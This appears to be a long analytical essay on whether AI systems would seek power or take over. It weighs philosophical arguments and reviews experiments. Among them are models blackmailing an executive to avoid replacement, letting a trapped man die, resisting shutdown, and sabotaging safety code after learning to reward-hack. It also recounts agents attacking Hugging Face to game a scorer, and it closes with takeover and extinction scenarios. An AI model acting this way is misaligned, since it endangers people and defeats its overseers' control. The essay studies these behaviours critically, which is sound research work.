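Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from anyone else. Thorstad emphasizes this point. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales can improve its position without disempowering anybody. Gallow even suggests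 that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

### Does training choose goals at random?

The figure of 3/4 depends on giving every arrangement of rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose goals that way. Developers try to specify good rewards, though it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking.

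Thorstad challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces Off with a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, in each of which it counts sheep. If there are nine such states and three outside, the best state lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12. By the reasoning that led us to expect the agent to resist shutdown, we should now expect it to enter Dreamland. If we accept that prediction, we can easily avoid the danger by adding such states. If we reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep and being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

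This does seem to defeat the argument from counting alone. A defender can still appeal to the content of actual goals. Cleaning a river, for example, requires a machine running in the world where the river is, and no number of sheep would change that. But this defence relies on facts about the goals AI systems will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such facts.

Thorstad's other example is about his own character. He could help an old woman across the road, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, so he would commit a crime in 18 of the 24 rearrangements of his values. This doesn't mean that he is probably a criminal, or that he was lucky not to become one, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. Training doesn't shuffle an AI's values at random either.

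Salib and Goldstein think the classic argument treats an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Like Heylighen, they expect language models to pick up fairly human goals instead, but they are less confident that this will last. They warn that newer training, which rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, could make the models' goals less human. They compare it to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes couldn't understand.

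Defenders of the argument reply that it requires only that power would help with most of the goals training might plausibly produce, not that goals are drawn at random. Clark cites Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), who considered only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This set of goals is much smaller and more relevant than the set of all possible goals, although their argument assumes that the agent does acquire one of them and plans accordingly.

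Another reason to take the default seriously, according to Tarsney, is that if agents with most goals tend to seek power, developers have to be confident that they have removed the tendency before they first deploy a system. He is unsure how hard that will be. Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models understand moral instructions so well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone on Earth tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible reasons. That is some evidence against the crudest misunderstandings, but a deceptive system could have given the same answer.

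### Weak goals, near misses and short horizons

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asks how strongly a system has to pursue a goal before it becomes dangerous. A perfect maximiser would take any opportunity that served its goal, but no real system can be one because the calculations are too large. Many useful systems might not come close, and Grace calls these weak pseudo-agents. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house, but it has no process for finding new ways to get houses tidied, so it would never try to take over the cleaning industry.

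Businesses might prefer systems like this. Grace describes an economy in which one AI tries to make Walmart profitable and another directs traffic. The Walmart system forecasts demand and plans its strategy, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because that isn't how it behaves. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers are as dangerous as the pessimists believe, customers have a reason to buy weaker ones.

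*Misalignment or misuse?* answers that a system needn't be a perfect maximiser to respond to incentives. Training selects rules of thumb that work, and some of these will be ways of gaining power. Planning is also so useful that a very general AI would probably do it. Grace herself says that people, who are far from perfect maximisers, seem enough like them "to be alarming". Her robot is still a real possibility, but is least plausible in jobs such as research and business strategy, where customers pay for methods that nobody has thought of.

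Her next objection is that an AI with almost the right values might still have good ones. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after longer reflection, so good values span a range. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single ingredient such as boredom could produce a future that repeats the same perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face looks terrible without a nose, yet image generators trained on photographs rarely leave the nose out. People omit things when they write down their values from memory, but a system that learns from millions of examples makes smaller errors.

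The comparison works well for systems that imitate, but it is less reassuring for systems that search for the best possible outcome. A program that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, whereas one that searches for the highest-scoring face could produce something unlike any of them. Grace also allows that training might accidentally create a system that only pretends to share our values, and whose real values could be almost anything.

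Goals can also be too short-term to justify a takeover. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game raising money for chess research. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so Grace sees limited commercial demand for AI systems with very distant goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* expects strong incentives to develop open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space. Both could be right about different products. A booking assistant can finish its work in an afternoon, but an AI that manages a company's investments has a goal with no obvious end date.

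### Treating human control as a cost

Clark's preprint drops the counting of goals altogether. He takes one agent with one goal and asks what people's ability to intervene does to its prospects. Let X* be how well the agent expects to do if nobody ever interferes, v the probability that somebody will, and L the average loss when they do. The agent then expects

X* − vL

Suppose, using invented figures, that the river AI would achieve 100 units of clean water if left alone. If there is a 10 per cent chance of interference, and interference would reduce that by 50 units, its expected total is 100 − (0.1 × 50) = 95 units. It would do better if people were less likely to interfere, and the same is true of an AI that makes paperclips or proves theorems. This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about how the AI's goal was selected.

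The argument, as Clark states it, depends on three conditions: the goal must take time to achieve, people's welfare must not be part of it, and the AI must see no benefit in being corrected. An AI could welcome oversight if it thought people might know better what its goal should be, or might catch its mistakes. Clark admits that the claim is almost true by definition once these conditions are met, and that nobody knows how many AI systems will meet them.

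We also can't predict what the AI will do just from how much human control sets it back. It could accept the setback, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, escape to computers they don't control, or remove their power by force. Suppose the river AI considers force. Success would free it from interference, and failure would lead to permanent shutdown with nothing achieved. If q is its chance of success, force beats compliance only when 100q is greater than 95, so the AI would need to be more than 95 per cent confident of success, and more confident still if the attempt itself used up a lot of resources. An AI that was doing well under human control would have little to gain from taking that risk.

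Clark's most surprising claim is that an AI that aims at human welfare might still manipulate its overseers so that they never use their power, even though it couldn't achieve its goal by destroying humanity. He puts the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in every million. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only the overseers, the harm would hardly affect the total.

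The conclusion depends on adding up harms and benefits in that way. The plan would count as far more harmful if the AI had to deceive the general public, or if its idea of welfare included everybody's interest in living under a government they can control. An absolute rule against manipulating anyone would also block the plan. Clark concedes that his argument excludes every developed philosophical account on which the autonomy of the governed matters. He worries that training will tend to leave out this value because it is hard to measure.

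### Some power or all of it

Nearly everybody wants some money, but few people rob banks. Thorstad uses this example to separate claims that the usual argument conflates. Power may be useful for many goals even if few agents pursue it, and many agents may pursue it without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because although the money would be useful, he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it wouldn't enslave anyone to get people to drink more of it. An AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or wanted something else so much that it outweighed their loss.

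*Misalignment or misuse?* summarises an argument by Nathaniel Sharadin, another philosopher, that accumulating huge amounts of power doesn't generally serve a goal better than accumulating moderate amounts. He also argues that disempowering humanity would have drawbacks as well as benefits, and that an AI might do better by working on its goal directly. The paper replies that an AI with enough capacity could work on its goal and seek power at the same time, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health. It adds that extreme power does help with open-ended goals. Total control would do little for someone who wants to have fun tonight, but a great deal for an AI trying to create as much pleasure as possible.

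These disagreements fit into one comparison. Let A be how well the AI's goal would go under total control, and M how well it expects the goal to go with whatever power it can get without a takeover. Let h be the importance it gives to the harm a takeover would do to people, and q its chance of success. If failure leaves it with nothing, it has a reason to try when

qA − h > M

For the river AI, M is 95 and A is 100, so a small risk of failure is enough to deter it. For an AI that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, M might be a millionth of A, so even a poor chance of success would be worth taking.

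But if the AI is so capable that it can't fail, q is 1 and the comparison becomes A − h > M. The river AI would then take control to gain five extra units, unless it gave the harm to people a weight of at least five. A modest goal therefore protects people mainly while a takeover is risky. Similarly, Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. He finds that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. A fortune and an army, for example, each make some things possible that the other doesn't, but absolute power would include both.

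People disagree about how we would behave in the same position. Thorstad thinks most normal people find world domination unappealing. *Misalignment or misuse?*, following Carlsmith, calls it plausible that many would take control of humanity if they could do it safely. Thorstad also reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment, many of which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The size of h would therefore depend on what the AI meant to do with people once in charge.

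## What do today's AI systems show about machine motives?

No AI system has yet had the chance to take control of humanity, so nobody has seen what one would do with people afterwards. But researchers can observe what current models do when a person is an obstacle to their goal. They have staged office scenarios in which somebody plans to replace the model, interrupted models with shutdown notices, and made them choose between human lives. There is also unstaged evidence from July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

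The same bad behaviour can have several causes. A model that blackmails an engineer might have a stable goal, such as staying switched on, that it pursues in every situation. It might be imitating its training text, which contains many stories about computers that turn on their makers. Or it might be confused about its task because two of its instructions conflict and nobody said which mattered more. Researchers can try to tell these causes apart by changing the test and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

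| Cause | Changes that should stop the behaviour | Changes that should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goal | Making the behaviour useless for the goal | New wording, a new plot, a different task |
| Imitation of stories | Removing the cues of a familiar plot, or training on other stories | Whether the behaviour helps with the task |
| Confused task-following | Saying which instruction comes first, or removing the conflict | Raising the stakes for the model itself |

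The causes can mix, and a model with a stable goal could hide it whenever it suspected a test.

### Blackmail at the office

In June 2025 Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested sixteen models from several developers. In the best-known test, the model managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair, and that he planned to wipe the model at five o'clock and install one with different priorities.

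Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, but in a version adapted for them, they blackmailed him in 9 and 1 per cent of runs, respectively.

A harsher test trapped the executive in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. The model could cancel an automatic alert to the emergency services, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues called this scene extremely contrived, and it does seem so. Still, the model had a familiar reason to let the man die, which was to get him out of the way, as a burglar might poison a guard dog.

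Confusion about the task doesn't explain all of this. Lynch and colleagues also ran the blackmail test without giving the model any particular goal, and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or rejected what the emails said about the replacement. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup. Blackmail almost disappeared when they removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, so the models weren't doing it for its own sake.

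Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote whether it thought the scene was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the scene was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the scene was a test. That counts against the idea that it was just playing along with the testers. It could still have been imitating, because a model can treat a scene as real and continue it the way such scenes usually go.

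### New stories and better scores

Anthropic's newer models no longer fail this test. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on it. How Anthropic achieved this is some evidence about why earlier models failed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training after the blackmail results. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now blames the behavior mostly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Part of the remedy was a new set of stories in which AIs face similar predicaments, behave well, and explain their reasons.

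Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very like the blackmail scene cut the blackmail rate but didn't improve the model's results on a separate assessment. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow did improve alignment more broadly, although these texts looked nothing like the tests.

If training on new stories changes the behaviour, the old stories probably contributed to it. But this is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because training also shapes a model's goals, and better stories might have given it a better goal rather than a better role to imitate. The blackmail test has also become famous, so a model may recognise it. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, says that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When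 researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, misbehaviour rose in some tests. A score of zero therefore shows that a model behaves well in that scenario, but it is weaker evidence of why.

Test scenarios that don't resemble the training material are a better check. The UK government's AI Security Institute places models in a simulated AI company and checks whether they sabotage safety research. It has tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran new simulations on models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 (Anthropic 2026). The researchers were searching for serious misbehaviour, so their results can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary use.

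### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested models in a more mundane setting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the most comprehensive version of the test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

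Explicitly telling the models in the user's prompt to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Adding that it should comply even if this interrupted its work reduced Grok 4's resistance only to 67 per cent. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

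Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, thought it might simply have been unclear which instruction the models should follow. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The test used a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem and let the shutdown happen.

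| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The fourth version matters most here because a model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, and Gemini didn't resist at all. Its written reasoning also suggested that it often took the notice for part of a puzzle. In the 84 per cent version, it considered this possibility in 89 per cent of the runs where it didn't comply. The clarified instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

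A participant in a short training course repeated part of the work. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, against 23.4 per cent in Palisade's own larger sample, and in none of 100 with DeepMind's. A run of zeros can still miss rare behaviour. If the true rate of resistance is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is

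(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If a model misbehaves in about 3 per cent of runs, there is still a 5 per cent chance that 100 test runs will show no misbehaviour. With 1,000 test runs, the same is true of a model that misbehaves in about 0.3 per cent of runs. A rate that low may be good enough for one chatbot, but a company might run the same model millions of times a day.

Confused task-following best explains these results, and Palisade's researchers largely agree. They attribute the resistance mainly to a drive to finish the task and never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4. The models tested date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

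The researchers still disagree about how reassuring the explanation is. In the discussion below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one participant distinguishes a dangerous tool, which takes its goal from the prompt, from a dangerous agent, which carries a goal from one context to another. On this view, developers can control the tool by telling it which instruction takes priority. A critic replies that a model doesn't need a lasting survival goal, because it can work out in each new task that it can't finish if somebody switches it off. This is a small-scale form of instrumental convergence, and it would cause problems wherever nobody had written the clarifying instruction. Futurism quotes Palisade's warning that real users will often give AI systems conflicting instructions.

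### How bad code produced a villain

The closest thing to active hostility in a current model came from an experiment on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about other topics, such as its thoughts on humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported rates of up to 50 per cent, with more capable models more susceptible.

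Nothing in the training examples mentioned slavery, or people in general. One control experiment suggests where the idea came from. In it, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security lesson, and the model learned to write much the same code without becoming malicious. The sort of character the examples imply seems to matter. Secretly planting holes in a stranger's program suggests a crook rather than a teacher, and the model apparently adopted a crook's other traits too.

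Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found signs of this character inside the network (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They identified an internal pattern that is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active after the bad training. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model behave badly. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage from the bad training.

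Ordinary training can set off the same process. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's actual training. It went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research in 12 per cent of runs. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways. Much of the other misbehaviour seems to have come from the model's belief that it was doing wrong, or something that works like that belief.

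These findings are better explained by imitation than by a stable wish to rule people. A goal that a few hundred examples can remove isn't very stable, and talking about slavery is very different from planning to enslave anyone. But the villainous persona persisted across unrelated topics without further prompting, which gives some support to Redwood Research's suggestion that an AI could pick up a nasty preference about people from its training.

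### Why acting the part can do real damage

An AI agent that is only playing a blackmailer can still do harm, because it may have access to real email. A capable imitator will plan and deceive if the part calls for it. The Next Web makes the same objection to treating the behaviour as role-play, since the victim suffers either way.

Fiction has many scenes in which a powerful machine discovers that people want to switch it off, but very few in which it objects politely and waits. A model that imitates the more common scenes would be most likely to act like the villain when it had the most power and its overseers were most worried. Copies of one model would also tend to react to the same cue in the same way, so a company could find thousands of them acting this way at once.

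On the other hand, an imitator may be easier to correct. Anthropic's results suggest that different stories can change its behaviour, and a model imitating a film villain might copy his blunders too. A model with a stable goal would have a reason to work around corrections and avoid blunders.

In one case outside a laboratory, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own, offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. According to Anthropic, the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack put his reputation at risk, whatever the agent's motive. The agent may have been trying to complete its task by any means available, or it may have written what a resentful contributor would write, because online arguments between programmers provide plenty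 of examples.

### Putting a price on lives

The experiments described so far put models under pressure. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what models prefer when nobody threatens them and they have no task to finish. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to a legal right for AIs to own property, then showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and made them choose A or B. They repeated each question with the order reversed, so that a model that just favored the letter A would be counted as indifferent.

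From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. The model's answers vary, so each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fits well only if the choices are reasonably consistent, and the fit improved with more capable models. The largest ones rarely went in circles by preferring a parrot to a book, a book to a hat, and a hat to a parrot. Such circles turned up in less than 1 per cent of the triples that the researchers sampled.

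To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of people or other goods in an outcome and fitted a curve for each kind X:

U(N of X) = a ln(N) + b

When two quantities of different things have the same utility for a model, they give an exchange rate between those things. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Its own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs ranked above that of some people. If someone asks GPT-4o directly, its answer may be that it doesn't prefer one nationality to another.

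The shape of the curve is a reason for caution in interpreting it. Because ln(10) − ln(1) equals ln(1,000) − ln(100), saving nine more people after the first counts as much as saving 900 more after the first hundred. Few people would defend that as a moral view. The curve looks more like a measure of how strongly the model reacts to written numbers than a policy for deciding who should live.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a broader criticism. It found that small changes in a question's format can shift a language model's stated values more than the differences researchers hope to measure. GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities also largely disappeared when it could say it had no preference. Forcing a choice turns a slight lean into a preference, and enough slight leans can produce a large exchange rate between nationalities. A person forced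 to choose between two strangers' lives a thousand times would probably show some pattern too.

The study shows that models answer more consistently as they become more capable. It is less clear how those answers relate to behaviour, because picking a letter has no consequences for the model. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities predicted some answers outside the original format. Larger models also gave answers less favourable to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

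A stable goal would have to stay the same across new question formats and guide a model's actions even when that means giving something up. The values for human lives implied by the answers of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, haven't been shown to do both. Imitation can explain much of the pattern, since models learn from overlapping texts and their preferences become more alike as they get larger.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

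In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The best evidence about their motives is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and an investigator from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

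Because of a mistake in the benchmark, many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve. They had already found a shortcut to the required answer, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They attacked another company, Hugging Face, hoping its files would show them how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't included that check in the benchmark.

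METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The most common were to get information about the scorer or access to it (97 agents) and to get a solution or records of other attempts (89). Others were to get credentials or shared computing resources more generally (66), to explore in case something useful turned up (44), and to help other agents (21). The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, so the exact figures may be wrong, but they saw the same general pattern when they read the transcripts themselves.

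None of these reasons is a wish to harm people. The agents also did not put their own survival first, which is evidence against a general drive to stay running. Some deliberately ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of finishing, because the results would help the other agents. One agent with a large remaining budget was reluctant to give it up but concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

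METR found that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and found no case in which one decided that the attack was part of its assignment, so confusion is too generous an explanation. Some also had ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none tried.

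Imitation may explain the agents' tone. They greeted one another with wild excitement and spoke of a "collective" that deserved sacrifices, which sounds a lot like science fiction. Imitation is a weaker explanation for their several days of patient technical work on a scoring program. The simplest explanation is that training had made these models extremely determined to get a passing score. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the system might just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. The two views are compatible, since Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the same break-in whatever the system's motive.

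If the agents cared about passing the scorer, that could itself be a stable goal, one that models bring from training to every new exercise. Researchers could check whether passing was all the agents wanted by giving them exercises they can solve, or by convincing them that nobody will read the transcripts. An agent that only wanted to pass should then lose interest in Hugging Face, so it would be more worrying if one still collected credentials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants such behaviour traced to the particular training that reinforced it. METR's investigation of the attack didn't cover that question, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

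### Signs of concern for people

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face held back. One asked the others about emailing a researcher to request access to his data, and gave up the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering. An agent with the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines left them alone because it saw serious ethical risks, although it kept using credentials it shouldn't have had. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

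In Mazeika and colleagues' survey, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power through physical force, though a few capable models weren't. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 reports that Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks when it could choose what to work on. In the blackmail scenes, it preferred to plead with the people in charge when the scene allowed it.

Concern for people can also lead a model to override them. The same system card describes a simulated drug company that was hiding evidence of harm to patients. Claude Opus 4, which had been told to act boldly, emailed the regulator without asking anyone. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives a milder example from a simulated airline help desk, where the rules didn't allow changes to the cheapest tickets. The model expressed sympathy for the customers in its reasoning and looked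 for ways around the rules, such as upgrading a ticket before changing the flight.

The doubts about the blackmail results apply to this evidence too. A model may be kind because it is playing a helpful assistant, or because the task seems to require it. Training on 6,000 examples of bad code can turn a helpful character into one that talks of enslaving people, so the helpful character isn't very stable. But when Anthropic trained Claude on stories about admirable AIs, its behaviour improved in tests that looked nothing like the stories, so its concern for people isn't limited to situations like those in its training. Nobody has tested whether that concern would last in a system powerful enough to ignore its overseers.

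## Would an AI in power kill people or spare them?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people and powerful enough to do as it likes. He thinks it would kill everybody. Many people instead expect an indifferent superintelligence to leave us alone, as a walker in the woods leaves beetles alone.

### What indifference alone would lead to

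Living things store energy. Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, so an AI in a hurry could burn it to get started faster. One reader objected that the biosphere took a long time to store this energy and that the AI could burn it only once. Another replied that the AI could burn the biosphere and then put solar panels in its place.

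The AI could take energy from both the Sun and our forests, even though the Sun holds far more. Forests and people would be worth collecting as long as they yielded more energy than the AI used to collect them. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, Earth would freeze even if nothing touched it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Soares at length below the post. Christiano thinks that the by-products of rapid industry are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Heat alone could be enough. Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If factories released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, its absolute temperature would rise by a factor of about

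⁴√2 ≈ 1.19

which would take the average from 15°C to nearly 70°C. Human energy use is now roughly a six-thousandth of what Earth absorbs. If it doubled every year, it would catch up in about thirteen years.

People could also become a threat again by building a second superintelligence, which might be able to stop the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever while they tried to evade surveillance. One of his readers suggested that destroying the world's technology would be easier still, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. But most people depend on that technology for food, so destroying it might kill most of them too.

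If an AI gives no weight to people's lives, any gain from killing them, however small, is enough reason to do it. Redwood Research agrees with Soares that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of its industry. But if the gain is very small, even a very weak preference for people to live would outweigh it. Soares accepts this. He is answering people who think an indifferent AI would be safe, and he argues separately that AI is unlikely to care about us.

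### What it would cost to spare us

Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Humanity's income is around $100 trillion a year, so the same fractions of it would be about $100,000 and $100 a year. We spend more than $100 a year on many things that most people hardly care about. Christiano's examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods we are pretty sure don't exist. An AI with a similar spread of interests could spare us without being fond of us.

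The price depends on how much the AI preserves. Redwood Research ranks the options:

| What the AI keeps | Rough share of its long-run resources | What people lose, besides power |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Probably under a billionth | Perhaps nothing else |
| Living people in shelters | Less than a habitable Earth | The natural world |
| Digital copies of people | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | The natural world and their bodies |

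An AI that cared very slightly about us might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on a computer. Redwood Research counts the scan as a death if the person would object to it after thinking it over.

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. The fastest way to build up industry would wreck the planet, so an AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to build more slowly. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that anyone who thinks AI will transform the world as abruptly as Soares's colleagues do should expect a delay of hours or days. Redwood Research estimates the delay only for the less demanding option of keeping people physically alive, and thinks it would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

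A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because space is expanding, and distant galaxies are continually moving out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out how fast this happens. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. For a month's delay, that gives

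1/(5 × 10⁹) × 1/12 ≈ 1/(6 × 10¹⁰)

or about one part in 60 billion. Even a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent. The proportions are much the same for any spacecraft travelling at between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. They assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as it does in the standard model of cosmology.

The AI would lose more by delaying if another civilisation were about to claim the same galaxies, but the loss would still be tiny. Suppose the AI could spread for a billion light years before it met another civilisation. If it left a year late at nearly the speed of light, it would stop up to one light year short in every direction and lose up to three billionths of the volume. If it left a month late, it would lose up to a quarter of a billionth.

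Guarding people would also take few resources. The researcher Carl Shulman, also replying to Soares, says that running several superintelligent AI police for every human would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use. That weakens Soares's argument about rivals, but the guards would have to be extremely reliable. If sparing people created even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the AI would expect to lose more from that risk than from a year's delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the risk of serious inconvenience below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

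### When mercy becomes expensive

These estimates assume that the AI is secure and patient. Christiano thinks people are more likely to die because one of those assumptions is wrong than because an AI is completely indifferent and uses them as raw material.

He considers war between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Suppose two AIs are at war, and each can double its industry every month. If one pauses for a month to keep Earth habitable, its enemy's industry will be twice as large. Together they would lose one part in 60 billion from the delay, but the one that paused could lose the war. Competition might also eliminate merciful AIs if those that devoted no resources to people grew faster and built more successors.

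Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Peace among several AIs wouldn't necessarily save people, because the AIs could divide the solar system among themselves and leave no share for humans, much as European powers drew borders across other people's land.

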